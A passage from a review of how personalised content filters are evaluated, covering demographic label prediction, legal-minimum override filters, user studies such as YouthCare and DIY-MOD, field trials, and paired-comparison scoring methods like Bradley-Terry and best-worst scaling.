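Since labels are expensive, developers may want to predict a new user's judgements from age, gender or education. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people in the United States, an average of 56 each. The labels came from five datasets in which people judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was.

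They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's label for each text. One version received only the text. A second also received the person's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an identification number for the person, which let the model learn that person's habits from their other labels. A fourth received the text, the demographic details and the number.

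When the test contained new texts labeled by people in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Using both made no real difference compared with using the number alone. When the test contained people who were not in the training data, neither helped noticeably. The number could not have helped with new people, but demographics should have if the model had learned how groups tend to judge.

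Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics had helped mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, such as the only Asian woman in her late thirties with a graduate degree. The model was likely using the description to identify the individual, since there was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. An evaluator who tested only people the model had already seen would have wrongly concluded that it understood demographic groups.

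The study used only four traits and mainly one small model, and Orlikowski and colleagues mention an earlier study in which demographics worked better than identification numbers. But their result agrees with the competition results on irony and paraphrases, where past labels helped far more than personal details. Tests of personal filters should therefore report separate scores for users with a labelling history and for new users.

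Telling a model about a user's background without training it further can backfire. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. Without one, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a profile tended to move the ratings towards those of majority groups but away from those of the minority groups it named, especially for offensiveness. This happened in models trained to follow instructions, the kind most developers would use. The study compared groups rather than individuals, but a filter that asked new users for their race might become even less suitable for the users it already served worst.

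### Filters that fit their users too well

If the user is the only authority, a filter should show violent racism to someone who tolerates it. In *Personalization up to a Point*, Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how far personal filters do this. They used 93,153 comments from Kumar and colleagues' survey, with labels from 15,563 people who each judged about 24 comments. They trained one model on the majority labels and another with a separate output for each person, then tested both on comments neither had seen.

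The common model had a macro F1 of 0.690 against individual labels, and the personal model had 0.746. Moscato and colleagues also looked separately at 155 unusually tolerant people, about 4% of the group by their count, who had mostly accepted comments that others considered hateful. Personalisation helped these people most, raising their macro F1 from 0.544 to 0.673, but they still had the lowest score. The personal model's average was 0.746 with or without this group, so it doesn't reflect their lower score.

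To see whether the filters would let illegal material through, they used HateCheck, a set of sentences that researchers wrote to test hate speech detectors. It contains 2,563 clearly hateful sentences and 1,165 harmless ones that look similar. The results for the hateful sentences were:

| Filter | Share caught | Sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Common model | 94.1% | about 150 |
| Personal model, average for all users | 84.2% | about 400 |
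| Personal model, tolerant users | 41.8% | about 1,490 |

The common model caught more hate partly because it flagged most sentences, hateful or not. Its macro F1 on HateCheck was only 0.613, which implies that it also flagged roughly 70% of the harmless sentences. Other users of the personal model averaged 86.6%, and the gap between them and tolerant users is better evidence that personalisation itself can weaken protection.

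It is less clear how many of these misses would break the law. Moscato and colleagues chose the European Union's Digital Services Act as their standard. The act relies on an earlier EU definition of illegal hate speech, which covers public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. HateCheck's labels mark whether a sentence is hateful, not whether it is illegal, and the paper's opening example is an attack on women, a group the definition does not list. The tolerant users also never judged the HateCheck sentences. The model predicted their reactions from a couple of dozen earlier labels, and for 62% of these users it flagged none of the survey comments used for testing. Some of them may have clicked "not at all toxic" to finish the survey quickly.

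The proposed remedy is a second filter that can overrule the personal filter. Moscato and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the legal definition, with notes on difficult cases such as reclaimed slurs, and had it return a decision and a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the personal filter would show a comment but the legal filter classifies it as illegal with a score that meets a threshold the platform can set, the comment stays hidden.

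On HateCheck, lowering the required confidence from 100 to 95 raised the average user's F1 by 8 points and the tolerant users' by more than 30. Even at a required confidence of 85, the legal filter changed at least one test decision for only a third of users. The filter matched users' own labels better for about 17% of all users and worse for 16%, and the overall average changed by less than 1%. But tolerant users are only 4% of the total, so they have little effect on that average, and the legal filter would worsen the match more on a platform full of extremists. Its recall of 99.6% was measured on HateCheck's blunt, artificial sentences, and real posts would be a harder test.

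The design is still sound, but evaluators have to score compliance with the legal minimum separately, because a single score against the user's labels would count each justified override as a mistake.

### Harms too rare to appear in the test

Most users will never label the worst material a filter has to stop. According to earlier research cited in *Promptimizer*, hate speech makes up less than 2% of posts on Twitter. At a rate of 2%, a random test set of 20 posts has a 67% chance of containing no hate speech, and a set of 100 has a 13% chance. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand posts, 90% of 100-post test sets would contain no example, so a filter that never catches that harm could still get a perfect score on them.

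Both studies led by Wang dealt with this by selecting comments so that an automatic classifier considered about half of them relevant. This gives users enough unwanted comments to label, but it inflates precision, the share of hidden posts that are unwanted. Suppose a filter catches 80% of unwanted posts and wrongly hides 10% of the others. If half of all posts are unwanted, its precision is 89%. If only 2% are unwanted, its precision falls to 14%. Evaluators who use an enriched test set should recalculate precision for an ordinary feed.

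Even an enriched set gives only a rough estimate of how often a filter misses serious harms. A filter that catches all 20 dangerous items in a test could still be missing as many as 14% of such items. Asking a parent to label hundreds of videos about self-harm to narrow that range would be cruel and impractical. Trained raters can instead label such videos for a common answer key, so that users, who have limited patience, are asked only the questions that no one else can answer.

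### Tired users and artificial situations

Users quickly lose patience with labelling. Sessions in the first study by Wang and colleagues lasted from about 100 minutes to more than two hours, and each student received $40. Watching one minute of each of 100 videos would take 100 minutes, not counting the time to build a filter. Gajewska and colleagues suggest letting users subscribe to profiles maintained by trusted organisations, which would save most of the work of setting up a filter. Testing whether a profile suits a particular user would still require labels from that user.

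People also change their minds, sometimes during the study. While revising a filter, one student in *Promptimizer* realised that it should not have caught a comment he had earlier told it to catch. If his labels held back for testing still reflect his first view, the filter will score worse for matching his second. Wang and colleagues had told the students in their first study to correct earlier labels if their criteria changed, which helps within one session. Over months, an evaluator would need to date the labels and collect new ones.

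The labelling task may distort the answers. The 37 students were pretending to run a YouTube channel, and they saw comments without the videos or the conversations around them. Missing context caused problems in *Promptimizer*'s three-week trial, in which ten real YouTube creators filtered comments on their own channels. One creator wanted to catch personal attacks on her, but her filter could not distinguish them from insults two commenters were trading. Another creator's filter for irrelevant comments was largely ineffective because it had no information about the videos. A test with isolated comments might have missed both problems, because the user labelling them would also have lacked the context.

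Tests of personalised research assistants have had a similar problem. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), real users raised aspects of personalisation that tests without users had missed.

Labels collected during ordinary use would be more realistic. A parent could press a button when a video turns out to be unsuitable, judging it with the child in the room and taking into account the mood that evening. But complaints, like regret, would miss most over-blocking, so the evaluator would also have to show the parent a random sample of what the filter had hidden and ask whether each item should have been hidden.

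## User studies with families and social media users

Testing a filter against held-back labels measures how often it makes the decision its user would have made, but not whether it saves parents time or causes family arguments. To study these effects, researchers give people a working filter, watch how they use it and question them afterwards. These user studies usually measure perceived accuracy (how accurate people believe the filter is), usefulness and sense of control. Some also record family conflict or changes in what people view and post. Perceived accuracy can differ from measured accuracy. In *Promptimizer*, students were confident in their revisions, but the test results did not support that confidence.

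### A filter that parent and child set up together

Zhao and colleagues built YouthCare, a video filter for families with children aged 8 to 15. It runs as a chatbot on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The team first interviewed 11 parents and their children separately. Parents complained that checking videos in advance took too much time. Some children disliked discussing their viewing with their parents, and one said such talks "usually end up going their ways". The researchers therefore put a chatbot between parents and children.

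Parents and children can set their preferences in YouthCare by typing keywords, such as "science" or "violence", and giving each a weight from −2 (strongly dislike) to 2 (strongly like). They can also forward videos and say which ones are suitable. GPT-4o, a model that can process images as well as text, derives keywords and weights from still frames and a transcript of each video.

The chatbot shows one person's list to the other, who can ask for changes. If they disagree, it asks both for their reasons, shares each person's reasons with the other, and asks whether either wants to reconsider. It repeats this step until one of them changes a setting or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The result is a joint list of preferences.

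When someone forwards a new video, the model scores it from −2 to 2 on each keyword and produces a report that shows the scores beside the family's settings. The report also suggests an age group and lists risks and benefits, using common guidelines based on film and television ratings and Chinese standards for minors. The family reads the report and decides whether to watch.

Ten parent-child pairs tried YouthCare for 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers explained its design goals and demonstrated it, then let each pair use it on their own phones, with at most ten minutes to agree on settings. Participants checked 89 videos in total, an average of 4.45 each. They then answered questionnaires on a five-point scale and took part in interviews.

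### What a rating of 4.74 measures

The average ratings were high for every part of the system:

| Part of YouthCare | Parents | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Setting preferences | 4.53 | 4.50 |
| Reaching agreement | 4.63 | 4.40 |
| Checking videos | 4.74 | 4.46 |
| Reports and summaries | 4.57 | 4.59 |
| User control | 4.60 | 4.42 |

The video-checking score combines five questions, on completeness, accuracy, recall, ease of access and satisfaction. "Detection accuracy" and "detection recall" here are users' opinions from a questionnaire. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the reports with independent labels for the 89 videos, so the study can't show how many reports were right. Recall is especially hard for a user to judge, because a parent can only notice that a report has left out a stabbing if she already knows the video contains one.

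Ten parents each answered five questions, and their 50 answers averaged 4.74. In total, those answers fell 13 points short of the maximum, which could mean, for example, 37 fives and 13 fours. The children's answers fell 27 points short. Both groups clearly liked the tool, but all ten averages in the table are within about a third of a point of each other, even though some parts worked much better than others. Most children found it hard to reach agreement, yet the children's average rating for that part was still 4.40. Participants also rated a feature for summarising long-term use, although the sessions were too short to produce summaries that differed much from the reports on single videos.

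People tend to judge a tool generously when the researchers who made it have just shown it to them. Half the pairs had also taken part in the earlier interviews and volunteered to return, so they were judging a tool designed partly around their own requests. Five of the ten parents were teachers, and the team recruited only families who already worried about online videos and wanted to do something about them.

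Zhao and colleagues defend the questionnaire by citing Cronbach's alpha, which was about 0.77 for parents and 0.78 for children. Alpha measures how strongly people's answers to different questions correlate. It would also be high if some participants were consistently polite and others consistently grumpy, so it is weak evidence that their answers were correct.

The lack of a comparison filter is a bigger problem. Parents might also have given 4.7 to a report with only an age rating and a list of risks. If so, the personal settings did not raise the questionnaire score.

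The interviews are more informative than the ratings. Some parents said that the reports missed things, such as a video's educational content. Some children thought the explanations were oversensitive, and one said they exaggerated minor risks. Parents also said that prominent alerts about slight violence made them anxious. Some of these complaints may be about errors, while others may come from families who disliked a correct application of the common guidelines. Distinguishing the two would require separate labels for each video. Zhao and colleagues conclude that YouthCare helps families identify suitable videos accurately, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that most participants thought so after four or five videos.

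### When parent and child disagree

Eight of the ten pairs agreed on their settings. The other two ran out of time and continued with the settings they had. If the ten pairs were a random sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

What counts as success is also unclear. The chatbot keeps returning to a dispute until somebody gives way, so a child who has been persuaded and a child who is fed up produce the same result. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system treats parents and children as equals when they are not. They could learn more by comparing the final weight for each disputed keyword with the weight each person first chose, since the system already handles these settings. If a boy gives "games" a 2, his mother gives it a −2, and the joint list says −2, the mother has won. If nearly every dispute ended that way, the chatbot would in effect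 be enforcing parents' wishes.

Some children did value the arrangement, including one who preferred chatting on the phone to a face-to-face discussion. Reducing conflict is a benefit that no labelled test would detect, but a family could get it without the right videos being chosen, and vice versa.

To measure the second benefit, an evaluator needs separate labels from the parent and the child. Suppose both privately judge the same 100 videos:

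| | Child wants to watch | Child does not want to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Parent accepts | 60 | 5 |
| Parent objects | 25 | 10 |

Suppose a parent and child each label 100 videos as appropriate or inappropriate, and they disagree on 30. A filter that always follows the parent is 100% accurate by the parent's labels and 70% accurate by the child's. No filter can match both people on the disputed videos, so the average of the two scores can't exceed 85%. If the evaluator asks the pair for one joint answer per video, the results won't show these disagreements. It would be better to report the disputed videos separately and say whose view the filter followed. The parent's view should probably prevail when an eight-year-old wants to watch a violent film, but the case for this is weaker when a 15-year-old wants to watch someone play computer games.

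### Preferences that change during the test

Some participants changed their settings after reading YouthCare's reports, and most parents said they made frequent adjustments. When the chatbot asked for reasons, some people couldn't give any. People often work out what they want by looking at examples. One of the 24 social media users interviewed for *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that people may not know in advance what will bother them.

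Changing preferences make errors hard to count. Suppose a mother sets "violence" to −2, receives an alert about a slapstick cartoon, and relaxes the setting to −1. The alert was correct under her old setting but may be wrong under the new one. If a questionnaire at the end of the study asks how accurate the filter was, she will probably rate how it behaved after she adjusted it and give little weight to its early mistakes.

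Her reason for changing the setting also matters. She may have realised that she doesn't mind slapstick, or she may still mind it but be tired of alerts. An evaluator could save every version of the settings, score each report against the version in force at the time, and later ask her to judge the cartoon again without seeing the report. If she still objects to it, she changed the setting to stop the alerts.

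Forwarding example videos seems to help people express preferences they can't easily describe. All ten parents gave this method full marks for meeting their needs, while most gave the keyword method a 4. But the model sometimes missed keywords when it inferred preferences from videos, and several participants got the best results by using both methods.

### Altering posts instead of hiding them

Adults who filter their own feeds may have to choose between seeing something painful and losing contact with friends. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* presents an alternative called DIY-MOD, a browser extension that alters Reddit posts to fit a user's own definition of harm. If someone recovering from binge eating asks it to filter pictures of food, it might blur the plates in a photograph of a party, remove them, or redraw them as an impressionist painting. It can also blur or rewrite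 text, or cover a post with a warning.

In the first of two user studies, 15 people aged 21 to 41 set up filters and browsed their own Reddit feeds in sessions of about an hour. They shared their screens and described their reactions aloud. Participants said they felt more in control and that the small label on every altered post helped them trust the extension. They liked being able to click through to the original when an alteration was too heavy-handed. Some worried about living in a bubble and even welcomed occasional failures, which would count as errors in a test of per-user accuracy.

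Some participants came across no posts that matched their filter during the session, so their sense of control must have come largely from setting it up. Several tested the filter by visiting communities where they expected upsetting posts, which made their sessions less representative of ordinary browsing.

The researchers also checked a sample of 75 text posts and 75 images that the extension had marked as altered, five of each per participant. It had changed all the text posts and 66 of the images. It had left the other nine images unchanged or edited the wrong area. Of the 66 changed images, 62 fitted the participant's filter, so the extension handled 83% of the 75 marked images correctly.

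The sample contained only marked posts, so this check could not find upsetting posts that the extension had missed. Such misses can be serious. In earlier interviews for the project, a person with a phobia of centipedes said they had reacted to a picture so violently that their phone flew out of their hand and broke.

The second study tested how well DIY-MOD ranked possible alterations. Twelve of the 15 participants returned for about half an hour, and each scrolled through 10 to 15 posts related to their own sensitivities. They saw two altered versions of each post side by side and picked the one that better met their safety needs. One was the version the system ranked first, and the other was drawn at random from those it ranked second to fifth. The estimated chance that a participant preferred the top-ranked version was 63% for images and 79.1% for text, compared with 50% for a random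 ranking.

The ranking was therefore useful, especially for text. But the researchers had selected the posts, so this study didn't test whether the extension could find upsetting content. Both versions were also altered, so the percentages don't show whether people would prefer an altered post to the original or to no post at all.

Participants' explanations showed that DIY-MOD could identify upsetting content correctly and still respond in a way that didn't help, a kind of failure that show-or-hide labels can't represent. Blurred text made one person more curious about what it said. Another disliked an image from which the system had smoothly removed something, because it left too much to the imagination. One participant wanted a random photograph of animal cruelty completely covered, but when the photograph was in a news story about a cruelty case she had been following, she preferred a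 painted version.

### What people want from settings, and who does the work

Jhaver and colleagues studied simpler controls, like those on large platforms. In interviews averaging 82 minutes, participants tried the controls on a practice feed of 30 comments. They could hide "toxic" comments with an on-off switch, block particular words, or use one of two sliders. One slider set how toxic a comment had to be before the site hid it, and the other set how many toxic comments to hide.

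Many participants were reluctant to choose strict settings because they feared missing something. One man had been troubled by a video of a beheading but still didn't want a filter to remove such videos. A woman who had received rape threats wanted to see threatening posts because they might warn her of danger offline. Asking only whether an item is upsetting would give the wrong answer about whether to filter it for both people, as with the toxicity ratings in Kumar and colleagues' survey.

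Several participants didn't know what the settings meant. They found "toxicity" and "name-calling" vague, and one couldn't see why the slider treated one insult as worse than another. If a user misunderstands a setting, a filter can apply it perfectly and still hide the wrong comments. An evaluator who checks the filter only against its settings would miss this.

Participants also disagreed about how much work users should have to do. One woman used social media to unwind during her lunch break and objected to customising it for free when it was "supposed to be fun". Another participant said he was too tired after work to click through options. Word filters were particularly laborious because users had to think of every offensive term and its alternative spellings, and one person felt uncomfortable typing a racial slur in order to block it. Two participants suggested that platforms should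 pay users for this work, since their choices could help train the platforms' systems. Many others were willing to spend the time because they didn't expect rules made for everyone to suit them.

Most participants still expected platforms to remove the worst material by default. Some pointed out that children and people with little technical knowledge may be unable to set up a filter. Jhaver and colleagues, like Gajewska and colleagues, want platforms to remain responsible for removing the worst material. An evaluation should include people who never change the settings, because the default is the only filter they get.

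The interviews can't show how common any of these opinions are, because Jhaver and colleagues favoured applicants who seemed familiar with such tools or likely to benefit from them. The practice feed also left out contested comments, for which personal settings matter most. The team used only comments from Kumar and colleagues' survey on which the five raters had differed by no more than one point. Some participants were frustrated that unwanted comments remained after they moved a slider, perhaps partly because the second slider chose at random which toxic comments to hide.

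### From one hour to several weeks

An hour-long session can reveal confusing buttons, but not whether people will maintain a filter. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a longer test of a tool that builds feeds for the social network Bluesky from written descriptions. Fifteen people, 14 of them academics, used it for a median of 11 days. The researchers interviewed them at the beginning and end and recorded their activity. Participants built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to remove or reduce some kind of content, such as posts designed to provoke outrage.

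Setting up a feed was easy, but people differed in how much they wanted to refine it. Four participants put in considerable effort and found it worthwhile, while five made few changes because their feeds were already good enough. Some participants never turned their wishes into clear instructions. One couldn't define the kind of post they disliked. Another wanted to see less about a political conflict for the sake of their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it.

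Outside annotators compared 420 posts from 14 of the feeds with the feed owners' written instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% not relevant, and said that 7% should have been excluded. The 7% figure may understate the problem for people who wanted something removed. If the 14 feeds had the same mix as the full set, only about six had instructions to remove anything, and roughly 17% of the posts in those six should have been excluded. The annotators also could not know what users had wanted but had not written down.

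Longer studies lose participants. Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested changes to Facebook, X and Reddit feeds with a browser extension. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 (55%) kept it for at least a week. A personal filter that lost users at this rate could look far better than it was. If the 55% who stayed rated it 4.6 out of 5 on average and those who left would have rated it 2.5, the true average would be about 3.7.

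Stray and colleagues randomly assigned participants to groups. Posts for the control group passed through the same server as everyone else's, but the server did not change their ranking. Both groups therefore had to install the same software and had similar delays. A trial of DIY-MOD would need a control like this, because the extension takes 5 to 15 seconds to process the first batch of posts, and users might blame the filter for the wait.

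### Overrides and reports from daily use

People who use a filter daily provide evidence about it without a questionnaire when they reveal something it has hidden or report a post it should have caught. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, describe two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial had 50,000 users with a filter and 50,000 without. The filter was the same for everyone who had it, but they could make some personal exceptions.

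In the first trial, the filter hid a comment if a user had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. A switch on each post let people see all the comments, and they used it less than 1% of the times it appeared. They may have agreed with almost every decision, overlooked the switch, or not cared enough to press it. The override rate can't distinguish between these explanations, which is another reason to ask users about a sample of what the filter has hidden.

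Counting overrides can also overstate a filter's mistakes. The DIY-MOD participant who became curious about blurred text might reveal a post and then wish she hadn't. Asking users after each override whether the filter should hide similar posts in future would make the data easier to interpret.

User reports undercount unpleasant content because many people who see it never report it. One of Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees went to do something else when he saw racist comments, and two others had given up Twitter. A fall in reports could therefore mean that the filter has improved or that its unhappiest users have left.

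Changes in behaviour are also difficult to interpret. Nextdoor's first filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because many people had read the comments before anyone reported them. The second filter used Perspective scores to hide offensive posts and comments soon after publication, and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Grüning and Katsaros followed users for 30 days in the first trial and 60 in the second, and found that neither filter had a significant effect on how often people visited or how much they posted.

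The filters may still have been useful. People without the filter in the first trial saw an average of only 2.4 reported offensive comments in 30 days, out of about 360 comment views, so there was little for the filter to change. The trials also measured activity rather than how people felt, and a filter could spare someone distress without affecting how often they visit the site.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a month-long experiment with a platform's feed algorithm. Among users with the highest previous exposure to toxic posts, the control group saw 38 such posts in the month and the treated group saw 49% fewer. Among those with the lowest previous exposure, the control group saw 10 and the treated group saw three more. Evaluators of personal filters should therefore also report results by users' previous exposure.

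### Designing a stronger study

A better test of YouthCare could give each family some reports based on the common guidelines alone, as a control, and others that also used the family's own preferences. A more demanding control would use another family's preferences without telling the parents. If parents rated those reports almost as highly as the ones that used their own preferences, the ratings would mainly reflect goodwill towards the tool.

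Comparisons can also reveal drawbacks that people might not mention when they rate a personalized system on its own. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview about their preferences. Some preferred the baseline because the personalized feed was too repetitive.

Participants should not know which filter is personal, since they may favour it for that reason alone. *Social-Annotate* (2026), a browser tool for research on social media, has a "blind" mode that changes posts without telling the user, and an "aware" mode that lets the user switch between the original and altered versions. Complete secrecy would be hard to justify with children or people who have phobias. Researchers could instead tell families that they will try two filters in random order, without saying which is which. At the end, they could ask families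 to guess which filter was personal, and if most guess correctly, the blinding has failed.

Each filter should run for at least two weeks, long enough for the novelty to fade and for families to come across some difficult videos. Researchers should also record what people do. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to field experiments, points out that browser extensions can measure time spent, clicks and navigation, and collect survey answers. The results should include families who stop using a filter, along with their reasons for stopping.

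Parents and children should judge a sample of videos separately and in private, before they see the filter's reports. The sample should include some videos that the filter would hide, but an adult should check those first so that the study doesn't show children material the filter is meant to stop.

Ten families would probably be too few to detect a small difference between two filters. If the difference between a family's ratings of the two has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a study with ten families would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.8 points. It would take nearly 60 families to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. The YouthCare questionnaire would also need harder questions, because parents already rate YouthCare's video checking at 4.74 out of 5, and even a perfect filter could score only 0.26 points higher.

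## Paired comparisons of filters and items

In a paired comparison, a person chooses between two filters or two items. This can reveal preferences that ratings miss, since a parent who would give two filters 5 out of 5 may still prefer one of them. To rank items, evaluators can ask which of two videos is less suitable for a particular child, and the ranking helps to build or test a filter. To compare filters, they can show a user the feeds that two filters made from the same videos and ask which the user prefers. That choice also reflects whether each filter leaves enough to watch.

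### Why ask for a choice instead of a rating

Some people rate more strictly than others. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) describe a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos. They feared that if volunteers rated videos instead, a mathematics video with very rigorous reviewers could score lower for reliability than a video on another topic with lenient ones. Strictness doesn't affect a comparison when it applies equally to both videos. If one parent would rate every video a point lower than another parent would, both would still pick the same video from each pair.

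A person's rating scale can also shift. For *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, 400 adults described a feed of Bluesky posts they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them to refine their descriptions, while the other half revised theirs with written guidance. The interviewed group rated even the posts from their original feeds lower than the other group rated theirs, perhaps because the interview had made them more demanding. The difference was so large that comparing ratings across the groups would have made the interview feeds look slightly worse than the other group's original feeds. But when the interviewed people compared their own two feeds, more preferred the one from the interview.

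Comparisons also tend to produce more agreement than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was still higher for comparisons when the number of judgements was equal. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.908 with a known order of quality, compared with 0.150 for scores from a marking guide. The difference was much smaller on a measure based on win rates (0.669 compared with 0.542), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

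A strict parent and a lenient parent may rank videos in the same order but want different cut-offs, which paired comparisons alone won't reveal. More agreement on rankings therefore doesn't always improve a personal filter.

Asking *how much* better an option is reintroduces the scale problem. One annotator in *WorldJen* (2026), a test of AI video generators, chose "clearly better" for 61.2% of answers and "slightly better" for 33.6%, almost always using two of the scale's three levels.

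### The Bradley-Terry model

Researchers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) traces the idea to work in the 1920s and notes its link to Elo ratings in chess. Each option has a score, s, and the probability that someone prefers A to B depends on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

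Solving for the difference gives:

s_A − s_B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

If users prefer filter A to filter B in 70% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model puts A's score ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, above B's. If they also prefer B to a third filter, C, 70% of the time, A's score is about 1.69 above C's, and the model predicts that users will prefer A to C 84% of the time. Evaluators can therefore rank many options without testing every pair.

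The predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every filter's score changes none of the predictions, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

### When opposed groups look like a tie

The standard model assumes that all annotators are identical, as *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) points out. Suppose half of a filter's users prefer A 80% of the time and the other half prefer it 20% of the time:

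| | Choices for A | Score difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | +1.39 |
| Group 2 | 20% | −1.39 |
| Everyone pooled | 50% | 0 |

Giving each group its preferred filter would match 80% of choices instead of 50%. Judging by the pooled result alone, the choice of filter would seem not to matter.

Collecting more comparisons does not help if the evaluator still pools them across judges. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of judges comparing a correct but terse answer to a coding problem with a polished answer that has a fatal bug. An expert prefers the correct answer 62% of the time, and two generalists each prefer it 15% of the time. Pooling the three gives 31%, so the buggy answer wins, and extra comparisons only make that result look more certain. A parent whose child has just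 had surgery could similarly be outvoted on whether hospital videos are appropriate.

Asking each person more than once can expose the problem. In the example of two groups, a person's answers to two separate comparisons would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two options are not enough to recover the full range of preferences when annotators differ, and that researchers need rankings of three or more.

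A consensus can reveal little about what one person prefers. In *TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026), nine annotators ranked videos that different AI models had generated from the same request. Pairs of annotators chose the same video 83% to 85% of the time when an annotator had rejected one of the two videos as unacceptable, but only 57% to 62% when both videos were acceptable and free of defects. The other annotators' favourite matched a given annotator's favourite in 34% to 55% of cases, compared with 19% to 28% for a random pick. In one case, all three annotators ranked the consensus winner second.

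These annotators judged visual quality and taste, not whether a video suited a child. If families' judgments follow the same pattern, families would mostly agree about the worst videos and differ about the rest. That would support combining a minimum standard for everyone with personal settings.

### A separate preference model for each person

Evaluators can fit scores to each person's choices instead of pooling them, but few people will make enough comparisons to fit a model from scratch. Some methods therefore share part of the model between users. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes one called LoRe, which learns a few dimensions from everybody's choices and then estimates how much each user cares about each dimension.

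Suppose the dimensions are medical content and danger. A hospital tour scores 1 for medical content and 0 for danger, and a stunt video scores 0 and 1. A family with weights of −2 for medical content and −1 for danger rates the tour −2 and the stunt video −1, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the family will prefer the stunt video 73% of the time. For another family with weights of −0.5 and −2, the formula predicts that they will prefer the tour 82% of the time. In practice, the dimensions come from the data and may not have such clear meanings.

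Simpler models give each person only a multiplier for how closely their judgments follow the shared scores. A positive multiplier, like a single strictness score, can't change the order of the videos. Yu and colleagues add a separate term for systematic disagreement, so their model can rank the videos differently for different people.

Researchers should test these models on held-back choices, as *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) does by counting how many of a user's remaining comparisons the model predicts correctly. A high score may still come mostly from pairs on which everybody agrees, so Tam and colleagues also tested pairs on which two annotators had made opposite choices. A model that treats everyone alike must score 50% on these pairs, and their personal models scored 55.2%. Personalisation helped much more when annotators shared a favourite, so it mostly corrected errors about shared preferences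 and seldom resolved real conflicts.

Simulations look more promising. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted a language model to each of several invented users, using 100 of that user's choices. The fitted models won 64% to 92% of decided comparisons against a model that weighted all goals equally, depending on the task. In six pairs of invented users, each user preferred the model fitted to their own choices over the one fitted to the other's. Swapping models in this way would be a good test for real families, though real people are unlikely to be as consistent as invented users.

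### Best-worst scaling

Comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical. In best-worst scaling, a person sees several items, usually four, and picks the two extremes. If someone says that A is the most offensive of four comments and D the least, those two answers rank every pair except B and C, or five of the six.

Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Ruddit* to score 6,000 Reddit comments for offensiveness. They made 12,000 sets of four, with each comment in eight different sets, and had six people judge each set, so every comment received 48 judgements. The 725 workers, all in the United States, supplied 95,255 annotations. A comment's score is the share of judgements that it was the most offensive of the four minus the share that it was the least offensive. Scores range from −1 to 1. A comment picked as most offensive 30 times out of 48 and as least offensive six times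 would score 0.5.

To check reliability, Hada and colleagues randomly divided the answers for each set into two halves, scored the comments from each half, and compared the results. Over 100 splits, the average correlation was 0.88. The scores are highly reproducible, but this doesn't mean that individuals agreed. Even if the workers had belonged to two opposed groups, the halves would have produced similar averages because each would have contained a similar mix of the two groups. Hada and colleagues also discarded all the work of anyone who matched fewer than 70% of the researchers' own answers on control questions, which may have removed some people with unusual views as well as careless ones. They published the individual annotations, so others can look for differences between workers.

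The scores also depend on the collection. A mildly rude comment would score higher among birthday wishes than among death threats.

For a personal filter, best-worst scaling would work better with text than with video. With the same design, a parent ordering 40 videos would have to compare 80 sets of four and would see each video eight times. Using still frames or short clips would be faster, but could leave out the scene that determines whether a video is appropriate.

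### People choosing between feeds

Research on parents choosing between two filtered video feeds is scarce. In the closest studies, adults compared social media feeds, which are mostly text, and no child was involved.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, 48% of interviewed participants preferred the feed based on their interview, 29% preferred the feed based on their original description, and 23% were neutral. Among participants who received only written guidance, 33% preferred the revised feed and 28% preferred the original. The interview therefore seems to have helped beyond giving participants a chance to write a second description.

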